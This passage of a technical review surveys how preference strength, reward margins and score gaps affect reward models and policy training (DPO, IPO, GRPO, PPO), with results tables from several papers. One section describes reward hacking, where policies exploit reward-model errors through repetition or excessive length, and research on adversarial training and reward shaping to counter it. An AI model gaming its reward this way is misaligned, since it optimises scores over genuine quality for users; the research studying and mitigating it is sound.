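The choice of pairs for the judge affects how much training each preference gets. The researchers built datasets with twice as many of these new labels as there were original pairs, using two methods:

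- **Random sampling** matches pairs at random. Each original pair appears in four matches on average, and training updates the model on it only when it is the stronger one. A preference stronger than 90% of the others trains 3.6 times on average, while one stronger than only 10% trains 0.4 times.
- **Iterative sampling** matches each pair with two weaker ones, so strong and weak preferences train about equally often.

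Random sampling works partly like a scaled loss because strong preferences appear more often. It is also easier than iterative sampling, which requires searching for weaker pairs before anyone has rated their strength.

### Accuracy on pairs and quality of answers

The researchers tested the method by training policies directly with DPO. The main experiment tests whether ordering preferences by strength is as useful as having the ratings themselves. Its labels come from UltraFeedback's ratings but record only which preference was stronger. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model, UltraRM, scored the policy's answer higher than that of a policy trained with plain DPO. The results are for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six seeds.

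| Method | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

Discarding the size of the ratings apparently did no harm, since random sampling did about as well as the margin from ratings. Its slightly higher win rate is within the margin of error. It had a clearer lead on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% compared with 12.4%.

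Iterative sampling predicted held-out preferences far better than any other method, but its policy generated worse answers than those of two other methods. It was more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones. The researchers suggest that the method overfits to weak, noisy preferences, and that mistakes on strong preferences do more harm when the policy generates its own answers.

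The high accuracy of iterative sampling doesn't seem to depend on knowing which preferences are stronger. When the researchers reversed half of the strength labels at random, which removes all the information from them, its accuracy rose slightly, though the win rates of both sampling methods fell. In a second test, they reversed labels more often when two preferences were close in strength, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as they increased the noise. When a label is reversed, training updates the model on the weaker pair, so noise gives weak preferences more training. But this can't fully explain the 80% accuracy, because plain DPO also trains on every pair equally often and reached only 71%.

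The researchers then used GPT-4.1 as the judge on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a more realistic test because no ratings went into the new labels. GPT-4.1 called 7.9% of the matches ties and agreed with the order of the ratings in 75.4% of the rest. Random sampling again had the highest win rate, 62.2% against 56.9% for the margin from ratings. RewardBench scores differed little, and the scaled loss was slightly more accurate on held-out pairs.

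Some of that 5-point lead may come from extra training. With twice as many labels as pairs, the method makes twice as many updates as one epoch of DPO. On the full dataset, the researchers also trained the alternatives for two epochs, and none reached a win rate above 59.5%, so extra updates don't explain the result there, but they may on small datasets. With 7,500 pairs and the same number of updates for each method, random sampling had a 57% win rate, compared with 60% for the margin from ratings. Doubling the labels and updates for random sampling raised its win rate to 71%, and doubling them again raised it to 77%. The researchers don't report a two-epoch comparison for the GPT-4.1 experiment.

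### Cost, noise and assumptions

| Source of strength | Extra cost | Main source of noise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models | Ten training runs | Biases that all ten share | The models' gaps reflect preference strength |
| The model's text probabilities | Little computation | Response length, if losses are sums | Good writers of responses are good judges of them |
| Agreement among annotators | Three more labels per pair | Few annotators per pair | People agree more when preferences are stronger |
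| Response time | None if already recorded | Text length and other tasks | Stronger preferences lead to faster choices |
| Compared preferences | About two judgments per pair | Close calls between preferences | Judges can compare preferences across prompts |

Agreement has the strongest evidence, but it's expensive if a developer has to collect the extra labels. Kaufmann and colleagues' results on smaller datasets allow a rough comparison at similar cost. With 30% of the pairs and four labels each, the agreement method used slightly more labels than the plain loss with all the pairs and one label each. It scored 41.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.6% for the plain loss. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the agreement method scored 75.0%, compared with 74.2% for the plain loss after two epochs. The smaller dataset also meant fewer updates, which may have held back the agreement method. Still,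 a developer who wants a reward model for many kinds of prompts would probably gain more from labeling new pairs than from relabeling old ones.

Comparing the strength of two preferences also takes more work than rating one. A judge has to read two prompts and four responses for each comparison, and the tested recipe needs about two comparisons per original pair. A rating takes only one more answer from someone who has already read both responses. The extra work is worthwhile only if the comparisons are considerably more reliable than ratings. Earlier research on other tasks found comparative judgments more reliable than rating scales, but *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* took its labels from UltraFeedback scores and GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how reliably people can compare preferences.

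Estimates from reward models need no new labels, so they are the easiest to apply to an existing dataset with one label per pair. They are probably safest for finding suspicious labels, which a person can check before training. A wrong margin is harder to notice because it changes the loss without changing any label.

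## Do better score gaps lead to better trained language models?

Better score gaps can improve a language model if the training algorithm uses the size of the scores, but there is little direct evidence that margins or other losses that account for preference strength produce better models. Training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model tends to write, and the language model gets worse when the reward model scores worse responses far above better ones.

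### Which algorithms use the size of a gap

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, however close together its scores are.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO raise a response's probability by more when its reward is further above what the policy usually earns. If the reward is the score minus a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

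starting probability · e^(score/β)

A score gap of g between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(g/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 by 20. Tripling every score has the same effect as dividing β by three, so a margin that stretches all the gaps also weakens the penalty unless the developer rescales the scores.

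GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the overall scale but keeps the relative spacing. The two reward models in the table rank four responses in the same order and differ only in their scores for A.

| Response | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Normalized, model 1 | Normalized, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | +1.34 | +1.70 |
| B | 2 | 2 | +0.45 | −0.28 |
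| C | 1 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.57 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.85 |

Best-of-N sampling picks A with either reward model. In GRPO, the first model's scores raise the probability of B, while the second model's scores lower it because the high score for A lifts the average above B's score. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves, for a simplified policy, that the gap between two responses' normalized scores controls how far one update separates them.

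Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 10 or dividing them by 100 wouldn't change its normalized scores, so GRPO treats a group with scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 as if the differences were large.

### A safe answer or a risky one

The main argument for learning preference strength is that decisions under uncertainty can depend on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Knowing how the three outcomes rank isn't enough to choose between the two actions.

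Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The policy can refer the user to a pharmacist, which scores 0, or answer directly. A direct answer is correct 90% of the time, which scores 1, and dangerously wrong 10% of the time. If a dangerous answer scores −5, direct answers average 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the policy should answer. If it scores −20, they average 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the policy should refer, even though the three outcomes are in the same order in both cases.

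If the policy could tell in advance which of its direct answers were wrong, it would give the correct ones instead, and the order of outcomes would be enough to determine what it should do. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that the best policy in deterministic tasks depends only on this order. They still expect preference strength to help in these tasks by making the reward model generalize better.

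GRPO can lose this information even when the reward model's scores contain it. Suppose each group contains four direct answers and four referrals, and a dangerous answer scores −20. In 66% of groups, no direct answer is dangerous, so the normalized scores are +1 for direct answers and −1 for referrals. In another 29%, exactly one is dangerous. The −20 raises the standard deviation so much that the four direct answers average only −0.31 after normalization. Averaged over all groups, direct answers get about +0.54, so training favors them even though their average score before normalization is worse than a referral's.

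Normalizing scores within each group also removes differences in gap size between prompts. For example, a group of responses scored 1, 1, 1 and 0 has the same normalized scores as a group scored 1, 1, 1 and −100. Even if a reward model correctly measures how much worse a disaster is than a small flaw, that difference doesn't affect training with this algorithm unless the developer changes the normalization.

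### Accurate reward models that train slowly

To study what happens when gaps are too small, Razin and colleagues measure how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared score gap between two randomly sampled responses, so it depends on the size of the gaps rather than their signs, which determine accuracy.

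They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

If all of a reward model's score gaps shrink by a factor of 10, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time grows about 4.6-fold. The time grows because language models use a softmax function to turn internal values into probabilities. When likely responses have nearly equal scores, the gradient through that function is close to zero and changes too slowly for training to speed up soon.

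A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives all the likely responses almost the same score. Training can be fast even with a very inaccurate reward model, if it scores one good response much higher than everything else. Razin and colleagues prove this second result for a simplified policy that stores a separate value for every response, and they assume exact gradients.

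Their experiments used real language models but a simulated judge, a public reward model named ArmoRM that supplied the "true" scores. The researchers trained five reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, varying only the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself. The other prompts kept their responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth model used the true scores but squeezed them closer together without changing their order. The researchers put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

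| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using an algorithm that subtracts the average score of other responses to the same prompt from each response's score, without dividing by the standard deviation. Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true score much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true scores.

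After one epoch, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, and the squeezed one, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, strongly influences them. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement.

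The advantage of high variance also faded with longer training. When the reward model was imperfect, the true score leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models had drifted less from the starting model at the same true score.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true score. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, which is a problem for benchmarks that rank reward models regardless of the policy they will train.

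These results don't mean that a margin would speed up training. A margin that stretches every gap equally makes no difference once the reward models are on a common scale. To speed up training, a margin would have to widen the gaps between the policy's own responses relative to other gaps. In the experiment, the researchers doubled the variance by changing where the training pairs came from, without changing the loss. Developers who want more useful gaps could therefore start by collecting comparisons between their own policy's responses.

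GRPO should also reduce the problem, since it rescales the scores in each group to the same standard deviation, even when the gaps are small. Razin and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GRPO and think the theory is relevant to it too, but the theory applies most directly to algorithms that don't normalize each group.

### When the largest gaps are wrong

Training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that accuracy on existing comparisons offers little protection against this, because the reward model's errors may be small on average, but optimization concentrates on responses where they are large and positive. This is called reward hacking, and common signs are repetition and excessive length.

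In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to produce poor answers that a reward model scored highly and that were unlike the reward model's training data. The method reliably found weaknesses in large reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Adding these answers to the training data made the reward model more robust and improved the policies trained with it.

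Limiting the size of the scores is another remedy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace each score r with

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Raising the gap from 0 to 3 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.95, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05. An exaggerated gap therefore earns the policy very little.

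The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for some of the methods they tested.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
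| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to a reference response | 70.8% |

The raw scores kept rising while the policy's answers got worse. Weak constraints on the policy probably caused some of this collapse. Raising the penalty for drift from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw score but improved the win rate. Capping the score also improved the win rate.

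Standardizing the scores didn't help, so their overall scale can't have been the whole problem. Clipping failed too, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean, which rises as the policy finds higher-scoring responses. Meta also standardized its scores before PPO, after finding that margins gave their distribution two peaks, but Fu and colleagues' results suggest that standardization may not be enough when a few responses have undeservedly high scores.

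Fu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to PPO's critic, a second network that predicts the reward the policy will receive. Very large rewards make this prediction harder, and the critic's errors then distort the policy's updates. In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the sigmoid reward consistently worked better than the raw score with PPO and with another algorithm that uses a critic. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and already normalizes the scores.

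*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats reshaping rewards as only part of the solution. It argues that reshaped rewards still fail under excessive optimization, and that gentler optimization can't fix an unreliable reward.

### Training on ranks alone

If the size of the gaps is unreliable, a developer can discard it and use only the ranking. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's normalized scores with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response in a group to −2 for the worst. In the example with four responses, both reward models' scores would become 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also proposes rewards based on rank, because reward models' absolute scores vary too much for stable training.

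Choi and colleagues used a rank-based method to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt and existing reward models. GPT-5 compared these models' answers with those of models trained by GRPO for the same number of steps. At 8 billion parameters, the rank-based models won an average of 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat, across eight stages of training and three sampling temperatures.

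Part of this lead may come from faster training. With eight responses, the rank-based values are about 31% larger than GRPO's normalized scores (by root mean square), which makes the drift penalty relatively weaker. The rank-based policies also drifted faster. They reached GRPO's best validation score in about half the steps, but their answers at that point were about as good as the final GRPO policy's, with win rates of 50% to 53%. Comparing the policies at equal drift would better show whether the ranks themselves helped.

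Discarding the score gaps did no visible harm, which suggests that the gaps in these reward models carried little information that GRPO could use. A reward model trained with preference strength might space its scores better, but Choi and colleagues didn't test one.

Using ranks makes the medicine example worse. In a group of four referrals and four direct answers, one of which is dangerous, the three correct direct answers rank first and the dangerous one ranks last. The direct answers average +0.57 and the referrals −0.57, no matter how dangerous the last answer is.

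### Gaps without a limit in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem with score gaps. The gap is β·h, where h is the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. When a pair has a single label that is treated as certain, a larger h always lowers the loss.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed in 2023 that if people always prefer one response to another, the best-fitting score gap is infinite, and the policy's probability for the rejected response goes to zero. This happens for any positive β, the setting meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, so β stops working in this case.

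Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared error:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at h = 5, where the odds have risen by a factor of 148. If h grows further, the loss increases, so training brings h back down. But the target is the same for every pair, so IPO limits the gaps without using preference strength.

Afra Amini, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell introduced DPO with an offset (ODPO) in 2024. It subtracts an offset from the gap inside the loss, and the offset is larger when the preferred response is much better. ODPO applies the margin loss to a policy, so unlike IPO it never pushes a gap back down.

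### Margins adjusted for uncertainty

A margin treats two "significantly better" ratings alike, although one prompt may be clear and the other so vague that annotators could easily disagree. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q for each prompt. They test two versions, and in both the result goes into the usual log-sigmoid loss:

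gap / q − margin

(gap − margin) / q

Suppose the gap is 3, the margin is 2 and q is 2. The first version gives −0.5 and the second gives +0.5. In the first version, doubling q doubles the gap the policy needs to reach the margin. In the second, the required gap stays at 2, but the loss responds less sharply to gaps above or below it.

Most prompts in the data have only one pair, which isn't enough to determine q for each prompt separately. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into five parts, train five trial policies, each on four of the parts, and use each policy to compute the gaps for the part it wasn't trained on. They then train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, with values between 0.5 and 2. Prompts where the trial gaps fall short of the margin tend to get a larger q. They don't claim that q measures disagreement among annotators, because it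 may also reflect other errors of the trial policies.

A third version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Without this step, long responses can produce large gaps just because their ratios add up over more tokens.

The main tests used HelpSteer3's preference ratings and two Llama models. The table gives win rates against plain DPO on 800 prompts, with ties counted as half a win.

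| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from ratings | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Soft labels (MMPO) | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Gap / q − margin | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| (Gap − margin) / q | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| (Gap − margin) / q, adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Ordinary margins helped only slightly. The 95% confidence intervals for the rating-based margin and ODPO include 50% in three of the four cases. The length-adjusted version did much better, and its answers were no longer than DPO's. For the 8-billion model, fixing q at 1 instead of learning the scale lowered this version's win rate by about 9 points to 56.6%, leaving only a moderate gain. The learned scale did little for that model without the length adjustment, but for the 1-billion model, adding it to the rating-based margin without that adjustment raised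 the win rate by 5 to 6 points.

The judge in these tests was itself a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 judged answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted method had a win rate of 21.6%, against 16.4% for plain DPO and 17.8% with q fixed at 1. Khorasani and colleagues used one random seed, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. They also didn't fully tune every baseline, and their method requires five extra policies.

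### Policies trained on both kinds of reward model

The most direct test would be to train two reward models on the same data, one with a margin and one without, and then train identical policies on their scores. Such experiments appear to be rare. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* includes one that uses PPO and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It compares the plain loss to a loss with only a margin added, and to three methods that also correct or soften suspicious labels. The researchers removed the penalty for drift to make any instability easy to see.

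Late in training, the policies trained with the plain and margin reward models both drifted rapidly from the starting model, with large fluctuations. When the reward model's training also dealt with suspicious labels, the policy drifted at a steady rate. Dealing with those labels therefore improved stability, while the margin had no visible effect on it.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. All four methods, including the margin alone, clearly improved on the plain reward model for the harmful prompts. The improvement was smaller for the ordinary prompts. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human ones 91% of the time, about as often as human judges agreed with each other.

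*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports a larger difference, but its method changes more than the loss on comparisons. It trains one reward model on both comparisons and separate ratings of several qualities. A policy trained with PPO on this reward model beat one trained on a plain reward model in 75.7% of cases and lost in 23.8%. With ten times as many comparisons, it won 71.3% and lost 28.0%. The ratings add information about absolute quality, so the gain doesn't show what better score gaps alone would contribute.

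Other tests of margins don't train a policy with reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) chose best-of-N sampling because PPO can be unstable and they wanted to judge the reward model separately from the optimization. Their reward models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected answers on 500 prompts. All their models had win rates above 50%. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so these results can't show whether the margin made the score gaps more useful.

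Higher accuracy at predicting preferences does not guarantee a better policy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the method that best predicted held-out preferences produced a policy that wrote worse answers than policies trained with some less accurate methods.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the gaps by keeping the order fixed. They would rank each group of responses with the plain reward model, then give the margin model's highest score for that group to the top-ranked response, its second-highest score to the next, and so on. They would then train one policy on these scores and another on the plain model's own scores, with the same normalization and equal drift. Comparing the two policies would show whether the new spacing helps.
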